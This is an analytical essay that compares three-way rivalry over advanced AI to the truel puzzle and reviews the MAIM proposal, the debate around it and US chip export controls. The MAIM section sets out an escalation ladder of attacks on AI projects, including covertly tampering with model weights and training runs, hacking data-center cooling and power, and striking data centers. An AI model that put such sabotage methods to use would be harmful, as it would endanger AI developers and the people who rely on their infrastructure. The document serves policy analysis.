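# What Counts as a Disabling Shot Between Rival AI Powers

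## What a hit does in a three-player duel

A truel is a duel with three players. Each has a gun and a fixed chance of hitting, each may fire at either of the others, and the last one standing wins. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces the puzzle to an encyclopedia of puzzles that Kinnaird published in 1946. The economist Martin Shubik brought it into game theory in 1954 under the title *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?* In many versions of the game, the players' chances of surviving are in reverse order of their skill.

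Three states that can each damage the other two look much like the players in a truel. In a rivalry over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the players are states together with their leading companies, and a shot might be an embargo on computer chips or a missile strike on a data center. One proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, would have states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. How useful the truel is for thinking about this rivalry depends on what happens after a shot lands. A player who is hit in the game is permanently eliminated, but a state that has lost a data center still exists, may well build another, and still has its own missiles.

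### The game worked through

Players A, B and C hit with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They take turns firing one shot each, in that order, until only one is alive. All three know these probabilities, each wants only to be the sole survivor, and a player may miss on purpose. Futility Closet (2010) gives this version of the problem, from David Silverman's *Your Move* (1971). What should A do with the first shot?

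The duel is easiest to solve backward, starting when two players remain. Suppose the player about to fire hits with probability x and the opponent with probability y. The shooter wins at once with probability x. If both miss, the same position recurs, so the shooter's chance of winning, f, satisfies f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f. This gives f = x/(x + y − xy), the formula in Ferguson's paper. If A fires first against B, A wins with probability (1/3)/(7/9) = 3/7. If B fires first, B wins with probability 6/7 and A with probability 1/7. C never misses, so A gets at most one shot against C, and wins with probability 1/3 if A fires first and 0 if C does.

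While all three are standing, B and C have easy decisions. C fires at B, because C would rather face A, who misses two times in three. B fires at C, because C will otherwise kill B on the next shot. A can now compare three choices.

- A misses on purpose. B hits C with probability 2/3, and A then has the first shot in a duel with B, worth 3/7. If B misses, C kills B, and A has one shot at C, worth 1/3. The total is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, about 0.40.
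- A aims at C. With probability 1/3 the shot hits, and B then fires first in a duel that A survives with probability 1/7. With probability 2/3 it misses, and A is where the deliberate miss would have led. The total is 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, about 0.31.
- A aims at B. A hit leaves A alone with C, whose turn it is, so A dies. Only a miss helps: 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, about 0.26.

SWI-Prolog's *Truel, or duel among three opponents*, a short program in the logic programming language Prolog, lists the same three values. In *Truels and strategies for survival*, Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) studied a version in which A, the weakest player, may fire at himself. They found that when C never misses, this is exactly as good for A as aiming at B, the last of the three options, because if A hits B, C will then shoot A.

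After A's deliberate miss, B survives with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63 and C with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, so the more skilled the player, the lower the chance of survival.

The weak player's advantage does not depend on these particular numbers. In Ferguson's example, players with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 win with probabilities of 0.33, 0.19 and 0.48 respectively. Shubik's version draws the next shooter at random, and the same three players win with probabilities of 0.296, 0.333 and 0.370. Under random order, though, the weakest player does better to fire at the strongest than to miss deliberately, because he is not guaranteed the first shot in the duel that follows.

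### Truels as models of conflict

Silverman asked whether the truel held a lesson for international relations. Dorraki and colleagues list uses in the study of political conflict, war strategy, elections and business competition. *When the Weak Survives* applies the game to Eritrea, Ethiopia and the TPLF, a Tigrayan movement, and concludes that the TPLF, the weakest of the three, has very little chance of survival while the two states are at peace. A's survival likewise depends on conflict between B and C. But the paper also holds that even the loser of a political contest gets a stake, whereas the loser of a truel gets nothing.

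The fullest survey is D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams's *The Truel* (1997). According to Math Tourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020), they thought the game's findings might make aggressive players more wary of quick but temporary wins. They also warned that slight changes in the rules can change the best play. The number of rounds is one such rule. With unlimited bullets, they found, a truel may end with several survivors because nobody wants to fire first. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour's *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (2000) studies players who never miss and know the number of rounds. In that case somebody always fires, at least when the players cannot make a binding agreement. One player survives if they shoot in turn over two or more rounds, and none survives if they shoot at the same moment.

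All of this concerns who fires, when and how often. The effect of a hit never changes, and it is the part of the game that applies least well to states.

### Five effects in one hit

A player who is hit in the truel leaves the contest, loses the power to shoot back, and never returns. Everybody sees the result, and the shot harms nobody else. These five things happen together when a gunfighter is shot, but an attack on a state's AI program can achieve some without the others. The worked example shows how much each one matters.

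A hit in the duel takes away the target's power to shoot back, because the gunfighter and the gun leave the game together. A state's AI program, however, is mostly separate from the means with which the state hurts its rivals. Export law, cyber units and missiles still work after a data center burns. Suppose that C alone, when hit, gets one last shot before leaving and fires it at whoever hit C. A misses on purpose as before. If B then fires at C and hits, C's last shot kills B. If B misses, holds fire or shoots at A, C kills B on C's turn. B's chance of survival drops from 24/63 to zero, and B no longer has any reason to prefer firing at C.

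A's plan depended on that reason. If B fires at C anyway, A is the sole survivor with probability 2/3, because B and C then kill each other. If B holds fire, C kills B, and A has no chance because C will kill A even when A's shot hits. A's chance of being the sole survivor, previously 25/63, is now either 2/3 or zero, depending on an arbitrary choice by B, which has nothing at stake.

*On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes a related point from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that a player who passes gives the opponent no reason to shoot back for the sake of survival. In the standard truel, a successful shooter need not worry about this, because the target cannot shoot back. The safety of passing matters more when a player who has been hit can still shoot.

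Whether a hit is permanent matters even more. Suppose that a hit only makes C lose one turn, that two hits in the same round also make it lose only one, and that hits on A and B remain final. The chance that C, the strongest player, wins then rises from 14/63, the lowest of the three, to 1. Even if A and B both fire at C in every round, the chance that both miss is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 per round, so eventually both miss and C uses its turn to remove B. After that, A must hit C every round to survive, and eventually it misses.

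A and B's shots still delay C. Left alone, C would need two rounds to finish the game. Under constant fire, C waits on average 4.5 rounds for the first free turn and 1.5 more for the second, six in all. The four extra rounds don't help A or B in a truel, where only the last survivor scores, but they could help a great deal in a contest where either might reach its own goal in the meantime.

The result also depends on players seeing who has been hit. A's shot in the second round gives A a 3/7 or 1/3 chance of winning only because A knows which opponent is left. A player who cannot tell may waste the shot on someone who has already been eliminated. Between states, both the damage and the repairs may be secret, so a government may believe it has stopped a program that is running again somewhere else.

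A can safely wait while B and C fight because their shots at each other never harm A. Suppose instead that each of those shots had a one-in-ten chance of also putting A out. A's chance of winning after a deliberate miss would fall from about 0.40 to 0.35, still better than the 0.28 A would now get by firing at C. Deliberately missing therefore remains the better choice with a moderate amount of spillover, but not if a player who has been hit can return.

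### Published versions with weaker hits

Several authors have changed what a hit does, though usually not to model war. Ferguson's contestants shoot at each other's balloons, and a player whose balloon bursts is unhurt. The mathematics is the same as if the hit had killed, because the player is still out of the game.

Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* also turns the truel into a model of persuasion. Three people hold three opinions. A "hit" converts its target to the shooter's view, the target stays in play, and the game ends when all three agree. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and a random order of play, the three players' chances of winning the ordinary truel are 29.0, 34.8 and 36.2 percent, so the weakest is ahead. In the persuasion version the chances are 38.6, 37.8 and 23.4 percent, and the strongest leads because converted players stay in the game. Once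 the best persuader has won over one of the others, two people hold the best persuader's opinion, and it usually prevails.

The same paper describes a league in which the losers of one truel return for the next, so a hit removes a player for only one game. Over many games with random firing order, the best shots win most often, so repetition removes the paradox. The paradox remains when the weakest player always fires first, and the most frequent winners then have an accuracy of about 55 percent.

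*Selective Competition* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2009) models a milder hit, which weakens a player without removing it from the game. Each player holds a share of a fixed total of power and divides that share between fighting its two rivals. If player 1 puts more into fighting player 2 than player 2 puts into fighting back, power flows from player 2 to player 1 at a rate proportional to the difference.

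The outcome depends on how far ahead the players look. Short-sighted players fight the weaker opponent harder because the immediate return is better. A player's share x then changes at the rate (9k/5)(x − 1/3), where k measures how quickly power shifts, so shares move away from a third and the strongest player wins. If players care enough about the future (their discount rate is below 4k/3) and everyone starts with less than two fifths of the total, there is an equilibrium in which each concentrates on the stronger opponent. All three shares then drift towards a third, and everybody stays in. The published version, *Drugs, guns, and targeted competition* (2014), applies the model to drug wars and mentions warfare as another possible use.

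The model fits AI rivalry awkwardly because, as in the persuasion game, the shooter gains whatever the target loses. Winning a customer or a voter works that way, but bombing a data center gives the attacker no extra computing power. The model also keeps a form of removal, since play stops as soon as one player reaches two fifths, and the strongest player then takes the final prize.

Military modelers include the losses but leave out the transfer. In *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018) gave each side a force that shrinks under fire and whose own fire weakens as it shrinks. Each side tries to maximize its own survivors minus everyone else's. Under these assumptions, either one side is strong enough to beat all the others combined, or they all destroy each other. When three sides kill at the same rate, the strongest wins only if it outnumbers the other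 two combined. With forces of 7, 3 and 3, the first side wins, but with forces of 5, 3 and 3, all three are destroyed.

In that model, being weak protects no side, but this result depends on the sides' goal as well as on losses being gradual. In a version where each side cares only about slowing its own casualties, the weakest regains its advantage.

Losses in that war are gradual and permanent. The closest thing to repair is in a model by Syms and Solymar (2017), where the armies also recruit. Kress, Caulkins and colleagues (2017) cite it as an exception in a literature that hardly covers wars with three or more sides. But recruitment is a steady inflow, and none of the variants has a player who is knocked out, spends a known time on repairs and then returns with the same aim as before. That case matters most for an AI program.

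### Removal, delay and the parts of an AI program

A removal is damage that puts the target out of the contest permanently. A delay is damage that sets the target back by a finite time, measured in months for AI programs. Reconstitution is rebuilding or replacing what a shot destroyed or cut off. A program's lead is the number of months it is ahead of another, so a five-month delay leaves a program with an eight-month lead three months ahead.

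The delay from a hit is how much later the program reaches a given point than it otherwise would have, which can differ a lot from how long the damage takes to repair. If a data center takes eighteen months to rebuild after a fire, but its owner finds equivalent space to rent after three, the program loses about three months. It may lose no time if the owner already had spare capacity.

How long an AI program takes to recover depends on which part the shot hit. The program consists of physical things, people and information, which recover in different ways.

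| Part of the program | What it is | How the owner recovers from a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that train and run AI models | Buys or manufactures new ones |
| Fabrication | The factories and machines that make the chips | Rebuilds, often with equipment that few suppliers make |
| Power | Generation, transformers and grid connections | Repairs, or draws power from elsewhere |
| Buildings | Data centers, with their cooling and networks | Rebuilds, or rents space |
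| People | Researchers, engineers and technicians | Hires or trains others |
| Methods | Code, training recipes and data | Copies what was written down, relearns the rest |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up a trained model | Copies the file, if another copy survives |

Compute means chips, data centers and the power that feeds them. A program can run short of compute, but not of its own weights. If a strike burns down the building where a model runs, and the owner keeps a second copy of the weights in another city, the owner loses only hardware and can run the model again once other machines are available. An attacker who wants to destroy the weights has to find every copy. A thief who steals them gains a copy, but the owner still has the original.

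Copied weights can't run without chips, and a copied training recipe is of little use without the compute to carry it out. An attacker who cannot reach the information can therefore still stop the program for a time by attacking the hardware. How long the program stops depends on where replacements come from. A chokepoint is a supplier or input that the target cannot soon replace, and losing one can hold up everything else.

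People fit neither pattern. Nobody can copy an experienced engineer, and training a new one takes years, but a rival employer can hire one away in a week. Some of what skilled people know is never written down, so their employer loses part of its methods when they leave.

Killing a gunfighter removes a player from the duel, but destroying one of these parts doesn't necessarily remove an AI program. To do that, an attacker would have to hit something the target can't copy, rebuild or buy, or keep hitting whatever it rebuilds. Nobody could be sure right after an attack that it had worked, because a program that will never come back looks the same at that point as one that will be back in two years.

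## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

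If only one state had superintelligence, it might soon have weapons its rivals could not resist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the common term "decisive strategic advantage" for this position, in which the state could get its way in every field of power indefinitely. A careless project could be just as dangerous to everyone if its builders lost control of their AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a threatening project before it nears completion. A government that foresees this has a reason not to begin such a project.

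They argue that large AI projects are already easy to spy on and sabotage, so the threat exists whether or not anyone declares it. They also recommend keeping projects vulnerable and making clear to rivals which ones would provoke an attack.

### From espionage to war

The paper arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where, which tells them what to hit.
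2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.
3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the target can see that someone has attacked it.
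4. Strikes on data centers. A state uses missiles or other weapons, though the authors think this will probably prove unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities. A state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

In the proposal, any attack on a rival's AI project is called a maiming attack. Escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets an attacker who is unsure whether the milder steps work try them first and see whether anything harsher is necessary, as David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025).

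Abecassis also separates two kinds of deterrence that the ladder combines. Denial means convincing a rival that an act will fail, while punishment means threatening harm elsewhere, so that the act would leave the rival worse off even if it succeeded. Threats of sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centers deter mainly by denial, because they target the project itself, while threats of wider hostilities deter by punishment. Much of the dispute over MAIM is about whether a state can rely on denial alone.

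The attacks also need a trigger, and Hendrycks suggests an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and so build their own successors. He expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and interrupt it. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for that, and that a state could also approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold worries in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals see too little of each other's progress, so a sudden advance could catch them off guard.

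Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They wrote that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argued that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threat. They agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but thought it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

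### Why a project would be hard to protect

A state could try to protect its data centers from sabotage, for example by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would cost much more. Its owner would have trouble cooling it and replacing its chips, and saboteurs could still get in through employees or computer networks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from the race.

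By the estimate for underground construction, if an ordinary data center takes two years to build, an underground one takes six to ten, so the owner gives up at least four years to avoid being hit. An owner who built in the open and lost six months to each attack could suffer eight attacks before losing as much time. These figures support the authors' view that no state in a hurry will bury its project, but they also suggest that a determined state might accept the damage and keep building.

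MAIM's proponents claim only that it may produce a stalemate that "postpones" superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. In the truel's terms, they are proposing delays, which together must last as long as that transition takes.

### Any one rival may fire

Under MAIM, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. The rivals don't have to agree with one another, so a leading state with two rivals has to satisfy both.

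But the rivals also have a reason to leave the attack to each other. Stopping the leader helps both, while the leader will probably retaliate only against the one that attacked. If stopping the project is worth 2 to each rival and attacking sets the attacker back by 1, a lone rival will attack, for a net gain of 1. When two rivals must decide at the same moment, waiting is worth 2 if the other attacks and 0 if it doesn't. If each attacks half the time, waiting is worth 1 on average, the same as attacking, so neither has a reason to change. Neither then attacks in one case out of four. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. The rivals avoid it if both know in advance which of them will attack.

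The state that volunteers to attack may well be the weakest. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, writes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In the standard truel, a three-way duel, the weakest player can wait because the other two are shooting at each other. But if the two leading AI powers race without shooting, a third power that waits falls behind.

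### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Abecassis doubts that any of the attacks on AI projects would do more than slow them down. Developers watch a model's performance closely while they train it, so they would probably notice tampering before training was over. They could then restart, or go back to the last copy saved before the sabotage. If a team discovers an attack three weeks after it happened and has a good copy from the day before it, the team loses about three weeks of training.

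Damage to the hardware would take longer to repair, but an attacker would have to reach most of the machines. A large program may use several types of machine in buildings run by different organizations. Once one site began to fail, operators elsewhere could turn off the power. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only a small part of the equipment within its reach. Abecassis expects missiles and drones to have the same trouble covering every target and to carry a much greater risk of war.

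He also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both. He had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. The results also depend on what the participants and referees believe about sabotage, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

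*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney (April 2025), gives further reasons to expect only a delay. The owner of a destroyed data center can rebuild it, or move training elsewhere in the meantime. Developers may also learn to spread training over many sites, making each one less important. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, estimates that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and says neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons.

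Hendrycks and Khoja see far fewer targets, because developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide. The two sides disagree partly because they are counting different things. An attacker who destroys a few of the largest sites may stop the biggest training run of the year but leave the country with hundreds of smaller sites and all its researchers. Whether the attack does enough damage depends on how far the country can advance its AI with what remains.

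Over time, the owner can do more with the chips that remain. One reader of Delaney's review estimated that the computing cost of training a model of given ability falls about threefold each year, so that a billion-dollar training run would cost about $4 million five years later. At that rate, a program that lost nine tenths of its chips and replaced none of them could match its old plans after about two years. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers need chips for the experiments that bring the cost down. Still, the estimate implies that the same bombing raid would achieve less each year, and that a state could eventually train a dangerous model on a small, hidden stock of chips.

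Delaney expects only a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to set a country back by years. The electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics over a huge area, including most things unrelated to AI. A state that threatened this would be threatening punishment on a vast scale, whatever target it named.

A rival could also close the gap without slowing the leader. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a leader's model weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the capability gap between the two states. Copying a file is easier than stopping an AI project, and the thief can benefit immediately. But Delaney doubts that China has enough compute to compete with the United States, even with the same models.

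### Whether a threat of delay deters

If an attack only delays a project, threatening one may not persuade a state to give the project up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its AI program whether it halts development to avoid an attack or refuses and is attacked. The outcome is about the same, so the state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

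The objection is based on an attack that succeeds completely. If sabotage would only delay a program, the government running it has even more reason to continue. Abecassis also argues that a delay is a minor drawback of staying in the race for a government that thinks it might win permanent security or lose everything.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful. They argue that even if a rival is determined to race, its opponents can show growing alarm through escalating interventions. They can reserve the worst threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the rival towards safer ones. The rival must also spend heavily on protecting itself, even if nobody attacks. If it does so while refusing to negotiate or let anyone inspect its work, other states will know how hostile it is and can consider what Hendrycks and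 Khoja call "sober next steps."

Their strongest point is that a rival can give up the riskiest methods without giving up its program. To see how much this matters, suppose a state values outright victory at 100 and complete defeat at 0. If it races without interference, it wins with probability 0.7, so racing is worth 70. If sabotage would delay it enough to lower that probability to 0.5, racing is worth 50.

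- If the only alternative is to abandon its program, worth 0, the state races. It would still race if sabotage cut its chance of winning to one in ten.
- If the alternative is a slower and safer program, with its rivals going slowly too, that might be worth 60. The state would race if nobody threatened it, since 70 is more than 60, but the threat of sabotage makes it hold back.
- If it suspects that its rivals will race anyway, the slower program might be worth only 30. Sabotage alone then fails to deter it. Its rivals would have to threaten additional harm worth more than 20.

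A threat of delay can therefore deter without any punishment if the target has a tolerable alternative and believes that others will hold back too. The numbers are invented, but the comparison explains why Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize inspections and verification so heavily. Without these checks, a government can't know whether going slowly will leave it safe or beaten, and may plan for the worst.

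The calculation also assumes that rivals can use the delay from sabotage to catch up. If they are too far behind, the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.7, and the threat has no effect. Abecassis adds in MAIM's favor that leaders often dislike risk, which the calculation leaves out. A high probability of losing a huge investment might stop them even when the expected gain is positive. But he thinks fear of a rival could just as easily make them reckless.

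Some of the other benefits that Hendrycks and Khoja list are real but are not deterrence. A rival that spends money on guards and bunkers has less for research, which slows it down whether or not it changes its mind. Interventions that signal alarm frighten a rival only as much as the steps it expects to follow. If each step delays the target by a few weeks and the next will add a few more, a determined government can plan for that. To change its mind, the later steps must include something much worse. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks outside AI, which would make it deterrence by punishment.

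Signaling also creates a problem for covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the target knowing who attacked it, since the prospect of sabotage discourages a project in any case. That is true of denial, but a government that wants to send a message through sabotage has to let the target know who did it and why. A technician who thinks a cooling system failed by accident will repair it without telling the foreign ministry. However, an attacker that reveals itself risks retaliation.

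### Deterring the attacker

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would have to consider this before attacking an American AI project, and that a missile strike would probably be riskier still. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Player B was in much the same position in the truel once C could fire a last shot after being hit.

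Hendrycks and Khoja argue that comparing MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, misses the point because MAIM works by preemption and doesn't require the attacker to be able to retaliate. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that the target will retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that seeking total dominance is itself an act of aggression, and that as governments realize this, norms will change and sabotage will look like self-defense. A threatened government might see it that way, but the attacker would be safe only if the government whose data centers had just burned down agreed.

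*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why a state might take the risk. In the paper's model of a nuclear standoff, the more damage the other side can do in return, the more a state must stand to gain to justify a first strike, so an arsenal that is sure to survive deters attack. In its model of the AI race, the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot strike back and there is no such deterrent. A state that believes this will want to act early. Until the race is over, however, both the leader and its rivals still have their weapons.

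Several responses published in 2026 consider how the target could protect itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals its model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient. The first plan is a form of punishment and the second is closer to denial, but here both are used to protect an AI program from attack.

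Mazarr combines this approach with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to preempt each other's progress. Each country would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. He thinks the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which a rival must attack or submit. If he is wrong about that, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

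His plan also conflicts with MAIM. He considers bunkers and spare sites a source of stability, but Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid them because rivals might take them as preparation for a bid for dominance. They disagree because Mazarr expects a rival that can no longer easily disable a project to calm down, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to panic and escalate.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by the former American national security official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States should do if China reaches human-level AI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he recommends trying to sabotage the Chinese systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts bombing last, as the riskiest option. His order of attacks is similar to the MAIM ladder, but in his scenario the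 rival already has the system, so there may be many copies to destroy.

### Delaney's estimate

After the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney reviewed the whole debate and divided the argument into three claims, treating the United States as the leader and China as the attacker for simplicity. He put a 70 percent probability on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gave a 60 percent probability that it attacks and delays American AI development by at least six months. If both hold, he gave a 60 percent probability that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent probability that all three claims hold.

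That figure is his estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. By his definitions, though, the first two claims already include a six-month delay, and their joint probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the attacks cause such a delay and the United States then gives in. In the remaining 17 percent, the United States continues anyway, so deterrence fails, but China still gains six months. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China was about six months behind.

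Neither figure properly counts the cases in which the threat works so well that nobody needs to attack. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected an attack and expected to back down. His second claim would then be false because China would not have attacked, even though MAIM had worked as intended.

The estimate also changes a lot with its inputs. Counting only milder attacks such as hacking, the reader who calculated the falling cost of training gave the three claims 90, 95 and 70 percent, for an overall estimate of about 60 percent. That reader expected sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another reader thought 70 percent was far too high for the first claim, because China's leaders would probably find the idea outlandish and could tell themselves that their own companies were close behind.

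Almost none of this has been put into practice for its intended purpose. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress, and named export controls as the one exception.

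## Chip export controls on China since 2022

Export controls are the only attack on a rival's AI program that a government has kept up openly for years. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. A Chinese company can keep the chips it already owns, but the controls reduce what it can add. The damage therefore depends on how fast the company would otherwise have grown, what substitutes it can find, and how long the controls last, since the United States can lift them.

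### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a license and whether to grant it. Its main test for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models since 2023, does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China, and so do some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia designed its H20 to stay below these limits. The H20's TPP is about 2,400, but it has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it better at running finished models than at training new ones.

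The limits on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from producing equivalent chips itself. The most important of these machines do lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns are printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use 193-nanometer light and expose the same layer several times to draw finer lines. Each additional exposure takes time and adds another chance of spoiling the chip.

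Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and many of the machines that make them come from the Netherlands and Japan, so a ban on American exports alone would achieve little. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses these. A foreign-made chip covered by the rule stays covered after being built into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

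### From chips to rented computers

The October 2022 rules applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower connections and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, but by then many H800s were in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 of them.

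That same month BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

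Throughout this time, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the data center ships nothing to its customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS (2026) restricted such access in mid-November 2026 with a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data center now needs a license if the center gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide this much access have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

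The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Chip factories abroad face stricter checks when they work for Chinese designers. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites reports that the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu.

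ChinaTalk also lists gaps in the rule. As written, it lets a Chinese company rent chips in Virginia. It exempts computers that only run commercial recommendation systems, and the owner of the two largest sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A court might find that the Commerce Department has no authority to license computing services. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation recalls that the department's own lawyers thought so in the mid-2000s.

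Asian data center operators are already acting as if the rule will work. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that they were offering spare capacity to American customers within days. The hourly price of renting a powerful Nvidia chip fell 7 percent from the end of October to late November, though the decline began before the rule came out.

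### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The United States has twice relaxed its position on particular Nvidia chips, and both times China then kept most of them out.

BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 would now need a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the H20 sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying H20s.

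In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the importer had to pay a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the country.

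| Period | Chip | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | Allowed sales | Allowed purchases |
| April to July 2025 | H20 | Required a license, which stopped sales | Allowed purchases |
| From August 2025 | H20 | Allowed sales for a share of the revenue | Discouraged purchases |
| January to July 2026 | H200 | Reviewed each sale | Let in very few |
| August to November 2026 | H200 | Reviewed each sale | Let in small numbers under import licenses |

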